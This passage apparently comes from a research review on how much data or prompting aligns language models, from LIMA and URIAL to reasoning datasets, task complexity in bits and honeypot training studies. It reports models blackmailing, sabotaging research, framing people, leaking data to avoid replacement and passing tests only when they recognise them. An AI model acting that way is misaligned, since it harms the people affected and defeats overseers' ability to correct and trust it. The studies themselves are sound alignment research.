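Lin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 instructions, with GPT-4 grading 800 ordinary ones and ChatGPT grading 200 harmful ones for safety, both from 1 to 5. On the overall average, the prompt did better than the developer's own fine-tuning for Mistral 7B (4.63 against 4.44) and better than RLHF for Llama 2 70B (4.74 against 4.67). For the weaker Llama 2 7B it did worse (4.33 against 4.47). The safety scores show how much the prompt changed:

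| Base model | Question alone | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Developer's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | not reported | 5.00 |

This fills a gap in LIMA's evidence, since each row holds the base model fixed. It also shows that a strong base model already has most of what it needs to refuse a harmful request. But averages hide rare failures. A score of 4.96 over 200 prompts could come from 198 perfect responses and two that were as bad as possible.

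The prompt saves a developer computation on training but adds 1,011 tokens to process, though the developer can process them once and store the result for later questions. Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL for everything, and think that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

### Small datasets for reasoning

Two groups reported that about a thousand examples could also teach a model to work through difficult mathematics. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 problems with worked solutions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 questions, mostly mathematical, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been post-trained, and tested the resulting model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American school competition.

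| Researchers | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None | 16.5% |
| | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% |
| | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% |
| | 817 selected | 57.1% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 26.7% |
| | 1,000 at random | 36.7% |
| | 1,000 selected | 50.0% |
| | 59,000, the full pool | 53.3% |

The two groups scored the test differently, so only results from the same group are comparable. Each problem is worth more than three percentage points. In *s1*, the model trained on the full pool solved one more problem than the model trained on the selected thousand, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on the selected thousand took 7 hours of processor time, compared with 394 for the full pool.

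Muennighoff and colleagues explain the result much as Zhou and colleagues had explained theirs. In their view, pretraining had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, and the examples activated that ability. This explanation fits well with the fact that only 53.6 per cent of the solutions in their dataset were correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning rather than the answers. They also made the model work for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score to about 57 per cent.

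Ye and colleagues propose a version of the hypothesis for reasoning, in which the number of examples needed depends on how much relevant knowledge the model already has and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how hard the task is. To test this, they trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 problems, and it reached only 10 per cent on AIME. The older model was presumably weaker to begin with, so the comparison does not show how much each model gained, but later work points in the same direction. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on between 8 and 2,048 problems. In mathematics, Qwen models did about equally well with any number of problems in that range, while Meta's Llama models needed the larger sets. A dataset that is large enough for one laboratory's model may therefore be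 too small for another's.

The number of examples also doesn't reflect the work that went into the dataset. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, had several models attempt them, and discarded the easy ones. They then collected solutions from people and other AI systems, and studied them together to decide what made a good one. Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59,000 solutions before choosing 1,000. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version of their data replaced Gemini's solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1. In both projects, much of the work went into selecting examples and building the models that supplied the answers. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that their handwritten examples took considerable mental effort and would be difficult to produce in greater numbers.

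### Seventy-eight examples for an agent

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the claim to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks until each task succeeded. The researchers then trained GLM-4.5, an already post-trained model with 355 billion parameters, on records of this work. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten such tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised the score only to 47.8 per cent.

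The count of 78 records understates how much text the dataset contained. The records averaged 42,400 tokens, or 3.3 million in total, more than four times as much text as LIMA used. Small size was also no advantage in itself, since a different set of 260 examples reduced the score to 29.2 per cent.

The gain may also be narrow. The researchers collected the training records in the same software environment they later used for the tests. Their example request, to build the board game Gomoku in stages, closely resembles one of the ten AgencyBench tasks. On other benchmarks the improvement was much smaller. The seven scores that Xiao and colleagues report outside AgencyBench average 45.6 for the trained model and 42.1 for the original. Without the software environment, the averages were 50.0 and 48.7. These results are good evidence that 78 long demonstrations taught the model to work in one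 setting, but weak evidence that they taught it agency in general.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

Several researchers have found that more data still helps. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared 1,000 random examples with 1,000 chosen for their similarity to the hard test questions. The score on those questions was 28.4 per cent with the random examples and 33.6 per cent with the chosen ones. Doubling the number of examples helped more, even though the selection had used knowledge of the test. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reported gains up to 500,000 examples and explicitly contrasted this with *LIMO* and *s1*. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, far above either small-data model. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

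Other work supports small datasets under certain conditions. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) showed mathematically that training on a selected part of a dataset sometimes beats training on all of it, depending on the amount and quality of the data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of training steps, many passes over a small set of reasoning examples did substantially better than fewer passes over a large one. Repetition may thus account for part of the success of small datasets, though nobody yet has a good explanation of why it helps.

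These results are easier to reconcile if a model needs different amounts of data to learn different things. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what alignment training changes and added only that to a base model. This made the model's responses safe and free of toxic language, but it still fell short of the aligned model in school mathematics and in answering misleading questions truthfully. The strong form of the hypothesis, that alignment training adds only style, therefore looks false. A weaker form, that style and ordinary refusals take little data to teach because the base model already contains them, has held up well. The hypothesis is hard to assess partly because "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to remedy this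 by measuring adaptation in bits.

### Which sense of "aligned" the experiments measured

LIMA and URIAL mainly measured whether a model follows instructions. They show that alignment in this sense needs at most about 1,000 examples, or a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, if the base model is strong and the goal is for most people to like most of the answers. LIMO and s1 measured mathematical ability, which is not alignment in any of the three senses, but their results support the same view of what pretraining provides.

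There is less evidence on refusal, mostly from LIMA's 30 prompts and URIAL's 200. It suggests that a model can learn to refuse most plainly harmful requests from very few examples. It does not show what it would take for a model to refuse nearly all of them, or to keep refusing when users search for a phrasing that works. Zhou and colleagues warn that an adversarial prompt can often lead LIMA to give a weak response.

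None of the experiments tested whether a model pursues unintended goals when it has the chance. *LIMI* came closest, because its model could act through tools, but Xiao and colleagues scored only how much of the requested work it completed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on chat did not prevent blackmail by Claude 4 models acting as agents, which is a reason not to assume that the thousand-example figure carries over.

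## Measuring adaptation in bits

LIMA used a thousand examples, URIAL used a prompt of about a thousand tokens, and other researchers have adapted models by changing a small fraction of their parameters. Examples, tokens and parameters are different units, so it is hard to tell which change is smallest. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three into bits by asking how long a program must be to make a given model do a task well.

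### Task complexity

In their definition, a task consists of the possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a function that scores the answers. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A program's score is its average over the inputs, weighted by their probabilities. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is then:

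K(T, δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program P such that score(P) ≥ δ

A program that solved 90 per cent of school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. A language model already contains much of this. Complexity conditional on a model therefore lets the program use the model's parameters, θ, without counting them towards its length:

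K(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program P such that score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ

The information a model θ contains about a task T is K(T, δ) − K(T, δ | θ), which is how much shorter the shortest program that reaches a score of δ becomes when it can use the model. The model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if K(T, δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning some program of at most b bits gets the model to a score of δ. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them with a small b and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as small or high, so they study how the score rises with program length instead of setting a threshold.

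The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks with many inputs and imperfect answers. As with Kolmogorov complexity, no algorithm can compute task complexity in general, and the choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant. That constant can matter when programs are only a few thousand bits long. The researchers use Python and do not count the code of its libraries.

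### Three ways to build a short program

The length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper bound on the complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs in three ways, each based on an existing argument that alignment is superficial.

One kind of program contains compressed training examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The compression uses the model's own predictions, so a token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. The program's length therefore depends mainly on the tokens that the model predicts poorly.

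Another kind of program contains an adapter, a set of small matrices that it adds to the model's existing ones. The standard technique, LoRA, trains only these small matrices. Each number in the adapter takes 16 bits, though the researchers also tried a variant that learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

The last kind of program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes preceded by an explanation of the task, as in URIAL. It places this text before each question and does not change the model's parameters.

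The researchers ran each method with many settings and kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score. The shortest programs on the resulting curve came from prompts, the middle ones from compressed training data, and the longest from adapters.

### How long the programs are

The experiments used three open base models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the score of the larger Olmo 3 model to 72.2 per cent.

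Most of the 4,358 bits are probably code. The script for the prompt methods takes 3,704 bits, so if this program uses a prompt, as the shortest ones generally do, the prompt compresses to about 650 bits. That is hardly enough text to teach a model arithmetic. More likely, the model could already solve most of the problems but did not set out its answers properly until the prompt showed it how.

Raising Olmo3-32B's score by another six points, to 78.4 per cent, required about 275 times as many bits. The program was about 1.2 million bits long, the size of a typical photograph in an image dataset. Even the longest programs did not raise the score substantially further.

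A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. All three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that software can check, such as writing only in lower case. Following simple rules about format took far more information than most of the gain in mathematics, which doesn't fit well with the idea that format takes little information to learn. One possible reason is that each kind of rule needs its own examples.

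### What post-training changes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the same models before pretraining, after pretraining and after post-training. Before pretraining, when its parameters were random, Olmo3-7B solved at most 1.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems with any program they gave it. After pretraining, it solved up to 67.6 per cent, but that score required a program of about 5 million bits. The post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits.

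SmolLM3 is a more extreme case. Its pretrained version reached its best score on GSM8K only at about 50 billion bits, which is roughly the size of the model (3 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 48 billion bits). A program of that length can contain a complete set of retrained parameters, so the hypothesis fails for SmolLM3 if δ is set at the model's best score, though it does better at lower scores.

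The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. But both model families were post-trained on data that included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap could partly explain the effect, and they ran two more tasks, including translation, to separate out its influence. The mathematics and instruction-following results are therefore weak evidence that post-training makes models easier to adapt in general.

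The information is also still needed after post-training, but it has moved from the program into the parameters, where the measure no longer counts it. For a developer, the 10,000 bits are the information needed for a last adjustment to a model that somebody has already post-trained on billions of tokens.

### Two objections

Earlier critics had argued that small datasets miss most of the possible improvement. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. Scores rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/k), where D is the number of examples and k is a constant for each model and task. Under this power law, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so a small dataset always leaves room for improvement.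 The law held across the range they tested, though it must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 per cent, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time.

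The task-complexity paper replies that the hypothesis never required performance to level off quickly. A task can have low complexity at 72 per cent and very high complexity at 95 per cent, and including δ in the definition allows for both. This resolves the contradiction but concedes much of what the critics had argued. Without an agreed b and δ, the hypothesis amounts only to the claim that many tasks have some respectable score that can be reached with few bits, which the critics could accept.

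Chen and colleagues, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, raised a different objection. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can acquire through changes to its output layer alone. This layer turns the model's final internal state into a choice of token. They trained it in Llama 2 to imitate the developer's aligned version, which recovered an average of 58 per cent of the aligned model's gain in mathematics. They concluded that the rest requires deeper changes.

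Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that there is no reason to restrict superficial changes to one layer. When they retrained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the best ones they had found. An output layer has many parameters, so even a small change made by retraining it takes a long description. The reply is convincing for mathematics, where a short prompt does more than retraining the whole layer. It shows that a change's location in the network is a poor guide to how much information the change contains.

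Chen and colleagues' results on safety are more relevant to alignment. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests.

| Version of Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 84% | 82% |
| URIAL prompt | 7% | 5% |
| Output layer adapted | 0% | 0% |
| Developer's aligned version | 0% | 0% |

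Adapting the output layer did as well as full alignment here, but training on LIMA's examples slightly worsened the results, perhaps because a model that has learned to follow instructions also follows harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues had left open whether the thirteen refusals among LIMA's examples had any effect. These figures suggest they had little, at least in models of this size.

### Information and effort

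The length of a program does not measure the work of finding it. A 128-bit encryption key is very short, but guessing it may take more attempts than all the world's computers could make. Training is far more efficient than guessing because each step indicates a direction in which to improve, but even a short program can still take a lot of work to find.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices turned these numbers into small changes throughout the network, and the model's score on GSM8K rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The training used reinforcement learning on all 7,500 training problems. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 attempts per run. The researchers also tried seven learning rates with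 three random seeds each, so selecting the best setting took 21 runs, or nearly 1.9 million attempts.

The training method also affected the size of the update. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached only 83 per cent, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a written solution has to learn its wording as well as its method, since nothing marks which parts matter. Reinforcement learning provides at most one bit of information about the task per attempt, which is whether the attempt succeeded, so it can take much more work to train a model this way even though the model changes less.

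The gain of 15 points may also overstate the effect of training 13 parameters. In a second set-up, the model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before this training and 91.8 after it. But its average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, compared with 55.2 when all parameters were trained. All the tests were in mathematics, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance.

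The program lengths in the task-complexity experiments also leave out the work of producing the good behaviour that the programs compress. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained every adapter on the full dataset, which for mathematics had 395,000 examples, but counted only the adapter towards the program's length. IFEval had no training set, so they had a post-trained Olmo 3 model write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts and kept the correct ones. The output layer in Chen and colleagues' experiment likewise learned from a model that Meta had already aligned.

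In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure closer to an actual training run. They add up the bits a model needs to encode each training answer just before learning from it, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. The difference is the useful information the model has absorbed. Suppose a model needs 5 bits for each of the first 10 answers and 1 bit for each of the next 90, and the finished model needs 1 bit per new answer. The training answers take 140 bits and 100 new answers would take 100, so the model has absorbed 40 bits. If the training answers are random, the model absorbs almost nothing, however long it trains, because they do not help it predict new ones.

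Measuring adaptation in bits is meant to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several model families and reported that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, in many cases a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, while recovering 95 per cent took thousands or tens of thousands. If refusing harmful requests needs only elicitation, it should take few bits for any model that can already identify which requests are harmful.

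### From a task score to a reliability target

Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that a model is "adapted" to a task, not "aligned", to avoid confusion with the literature on AI safety. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and formatting rules, and none involved a harmful request or a chance to pursue an unintended goal. Their method could in principle be extended to these cases by replacing the target score with a reliability target:

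K(ε, S, λ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program P such that, when P runs the model, rate(s) ≤ ε for every s in S, and the loss of capability is at most λ

The symbols ε, S and λ mean the same as in the definition of C.

The main change is that rare situations count in full. Suppose a rule of conduct matters in one situation in 10,000, and a model that has learned the rule saves 10 bits whenever it applies. Averaged over all situations, the saving is a thousandth of a bit, so a measure based on averages gives the rule almost no weight. Donoway and colleagues make this point about their own measure, and it applies equally to a task score.

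The program's length would then depend on how far good conduct follows from a few principles that the model already understands. Imagine 1,000 situations, each with two possible actions, in which the base model gives no indication of the right one. Specifying the right actions takes about 1,000 bits if they follow no pattern, but if one sentence determines them all, the program needs little more than that sentence. Researchers who think alignment is easy expect something like the second case, and a program that stayed short as S grew would be good evidence for them.

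Alignment would be harder to measure this way than mathematics. Anyone can check the answer to a word problem, but a test of conduct covers only the situations its designers thought of. The definition also selects the shortest program that passes the test. If it takes fewer bits to make a model behave well only when it recognises a test than to make it behave well everywhere, the measurement will understate the number of bits needed for alignment.

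As with C, any measured length is only an upper bound, and it may be very loose. One existing technique stores a fine-tuning update at about one bit per parameter, or about 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The entire mathematics dataset takes about 30 million bits, so that bound would be at least 100 times too high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not shorten their programs by combining training data with adapters, but they do not know whether their bounds are tight.

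Short programs can also make a model worse. Chen and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety training. A user's prompt is also a short program, and if 650 bits of text can make a model that is poor at math fairly good at it, a similar amount might make a polite assistant harmful. To meet a reliability target that covers hostile users, a model has to withstand every such prompt. So when a model is easy to adapt, aligning it takes fewer bits, but keeping it aligned is harder.

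Unlike C, K is a minimum over all possible programs, including ones that nobody yet knows how to find. A pessimist such as Yudkowsky could therefore agree that a few kilobytes would align a superintelligence but still expect its developers not to find them in time.

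## Data needed to stop harmful conduct in situations the training did not cover

In 2026, several groups measured how much training data it takes to stop a model from doing harm when it has the opportunity. They recorded a model's misalignment rate before and after training it on a known amount of data. These experiments come closest so far to measuring what it takes to align a model in the third sense, in which the model does not pursue unintended goals even though it could.

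Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so a useful test measures how far good conduct carries over to situations that differ in kind from those in the training data. Such a test is called out-of-distribution. If the training data closely resemble the test, a low misalignment rate may show only that the model has learned to pass that test.

### Training on scenarios like the test

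Kutasov and colleagues used three honeypots, which are test scenarios that offer a model a tempting way to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in an average of 22 per cent of runs across the three scenarios. Anthropic had pretrained this model before publishing its first study of such scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have described them.

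The researchers first trained on scenarios similar to those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which a judge model found that the AI did not take the unethical option. Despite this similarity to the test, training on these transcripts reduced the misalignment rate only to 15 per cent. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Claude's RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was also a poor judge of conduct in such situations.

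Better responses made a much larger difference. The researchers generated new responses using extra instructions that told the AI to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in both sets, but it gave fuller reasons in the new one. In one of the original responses, the AI mostly discusses its goals, then rules out sabotage in a sentence. In one of the new responses, it explains that altering performance data would falsify records and decides to state its objection openly instead. Training on about 30 million tokens of this material cut the misalignment rate to about 3 per cent, and 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 per cent.

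| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on an automated assessment that covers many kinds of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues regard blackmail as one result of a wide gap in Claude's safety training. They think that where this training gives no guidance, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in a sabotage scenario supports this view, because it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name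 other than Claude.

If they are right, training transcripts that resemble the test improve the model's behavior only in situations close to the test. They also make the test less useful as a warning, because the developer sees a low misalignment rate while the model still behaves badly elsewhere. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

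### Training on advice to users

In each conversation in the most efficient dataset, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude for advice. None of the scenarios shows an AI facing temptation, and Claude uses no tools and has nothing to gain. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks what share of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

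Training on three million tokens of such advice produced the same misalignment rate as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, a 28-fold reduction in data. Kutasov and colleagues give this rate as zero in their summary, but their more detailed results imply about 1 per cent. The model trained on the advice also had the best score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment, so the benefit extended beyond the three honeypots.

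The reduction in data depended on how Claude wrote and revised the requests and answers. Claude worked from a list of principles it had drawn from Anthropic's constitution. At the end, a new instance of Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer.

When the researchers did not revise the requests, the misalignment rate was 2 per cent, within the margin of error of the full procedure. When they omitted the final rewrite, it was 19 per cent, barely below the untrained model's 22 per cent. Similar conversations on similar subjects therefore reduced misalignment by about 21 percentage points with the final rewrite, but by only 3 without it. The number of tokens is almost meaningless as a measure of alignment difficulty unless their quality is also described.

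Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct itself. The ablation, an experiment that leaves out a step, is consistent with this but does not establish it, because rewriting an answer can also change its tone, caution and accuracy.

The data were also closer to the test than they first appear. To generate the list of principles, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, namely a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests. Three million tokens is therefore the amount of data it took to correct a failure that someone had already found and described. Preventing a failure that nobody has noticed may take more, and people who fear a catastrophe worry most about such failures.

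A team at another company has since reproduced the basic finding. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts the method to Gemini 3 Flash, using single-turn advice conversations that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and then refined. The researchers tested the model in four settings unlike the training data:

- as a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm delusions;
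- as an agent that can meet a performance target by breaking a constraint;
- in a version of Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios;
- in five-turn conversations with an auditor that adapts its pressure to the model's replies.

Training on the conversations improved results in all four, slightly in some and substantially in others. The team does not give the number of tokens, so this supports the method but does not show how much data it requires.

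Variety in the training situations also helps, even when it is superficial. Kutasov and colleagues kept the same chat requests from Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness, but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots.

### Training on documents about intended behaviour

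Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document training in a small experiment. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution, then on ordinary chat data. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots, but the misalignment rate still fell significantly.

A larger collection of more than 300 million tokens, including articles, podcast transcripts and some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. The best mixture, with more emphasis on positive stories, cut it from 65 to 19 per cent. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens.

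The documents used a hundred times as many tokens as the advice and left a much higher misalignment rate, but the comparison puts documents at a disadvantage. The researchers trained a finished model on the advice, and that model had misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on three honeypots. They trained a base model on the documents, then fine-tuned it on generic data, and reported the result only for blackmail. The documents also cover the whole constitution, so some of their content is unrelated to blackmail.

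Documents seem better for teaching a model what the constitution contains. When the researchers converted the same material into questions and answers, the model recalled it less accurately and invented more. They attribute this to models acquiring most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining and learning from chat mainly how to use it. But a model can know the constitution without adopting it. The trained models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe.

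To check whether further training would erase the effect, the researchers put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that had been trained on the documents continued to behave better than the one that had not. The researchers do not claim that documents would prevent bad behaviour if the later training rewarded it, for example by giving high scores to a model that cheats on its tasks.

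### The full cost of model spec midtraining

Training on documents might also reduce the number of fine-tuning examples a model needs by enough to offset the added training. Li and colleagues tested this with model spec midtraining, the method they had used to give two models different reasons for the same cheese preferences. For the safety experiments, they wrote a specification about self-preservation. In it, they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means, and they drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

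Researchers trained two models on documents about a behaviour specification, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent, learned that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The misalignment rate fell from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent respectively. Training on the documents alone also reduced misalignment much less than the combination.

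According to its page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, the comparison model for Qwen3 (*qwen-3-32b-baseline*) had been instruction-tuned but not trained on the documents or the alignment conversations. A member of Li's team explained in an online discussion that for these tests they trained models that could already follow instructions, to see whether the method would help with models already in use. The figures therefore don't include Alibaba's original post-training.

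Li and colleagues then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. When trained on the documents as well, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a comparable misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written-out reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These ratios do not count the training data in the documents.

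To include them, let n be the number of conversations needed with the documents, r the saving, and a the average number of tokens per conversation. Without the documents, the developer needs rn conversations. The documents reduce the total number of tokens only if the conversations they replace are longer, taken together, than the documents:

a × (r − 1) × n > 41 million

The experiment used between 1,250 and 80,000 conversations, which limits the possible values of n. A 60-fold saving fits in this range only if the smaller set has at most about 1,330 conversations, so the two sets compared must be at or near the ends of the range. The other two ratios allow wider ranges of n. The last column shows how long the average conversation must be for the method to break even.

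| Model and type of conversation | Saving | Conversations replaced | Break-even length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40-fold | 48,750 to 78,000 | 530 to 840 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 60-fold | 73,750 to 78,700 | 520 to 560 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 10-fold | 11,250 to 72,000 | 570 to 3,640 |

Suppose the conversations average 750 tokens, as LIMA's examples did. In the 60-fold case, 1,250 conversations plus the documents total about 42 million tokens, compared with 56 million for the 75,000 conversations they replace, so the 60-fold reduction in conversations becomes about a 1.3-fold reduction in tokens. In the 40-fold case, the total could be slightly higher or lower with the documents than without them. In the 10-fold case, the documents could more than quadruple the total if the reduction occurs at the low end of the range. Written-out reasoning makes conversations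 longer, though, which makes using documents compare more favorably.

Whatever the ratio, the documents themselves take 41 million tokens, equal to about 55,000 conversations at 750 tokens each. If a developer could reach the target with fewer conversations than that, the documents cannot save tokens, even if they make the conversations unnecessary. The documents also stopped helping when conversations were plentiful. With 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. Li and colleagues point out that the test could no longer distinguish the two methods at that level, so a harder test might still show a benefit.

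Training tokens are a small expense for a company. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 41 million tokens takes at most about 0.09 petaflop/s-days, around a fiftieth of the compute OpenAI used for InstructGPT's supervised stage. The better argument for the documents is that they lowered the misalignment rate at every number of conversations tested, which matters most when good examples are scarce.

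### Rules that the examples do not demonstrate

Researchers hope these methods let a model learn a whole specification from documents, so that it needs examples of only part of it. Baines and colleagues tested this with their fictional seven-clause shipping charter. Their documents covered all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples required compliance with only five. The models learned those five perfectly, even without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, and from 26 to 37 per cent in the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

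Many of the documents included stories of an AI applying the clauses. When the researchers replaced the stories about the two untested clauses with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank further. Part of the effect therefore came from demonstrations that happened to be in the documents. A developer who can't demonstrate the right behaviour, perhaps because nobody has foreseen the situation, should expect documents to help less than the headline results suggest.

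The documents' effect also depends on the training method. In a separate experiment, they changed how often a model followed the charter by 34 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

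In the same study, 164 profit-favouring examples undid the effect of the documents and made the model abandon its charter. The examples contained at most about 80,000 tokens, fewer than one for every 2,000 of the documents' 190 million. A developer who relies on documents must therefore also pay to keep contradictory examples out of the rest of the training data, and checking a large dataset that thoroughly could easily cost more than writing the documents.

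### Adding alignment data during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the largest intervention of this kind. Researchers led by Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They added documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations to one model's training data. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the data (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). They added the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly to a second model's data, and removed most text about AI from a third model's data.

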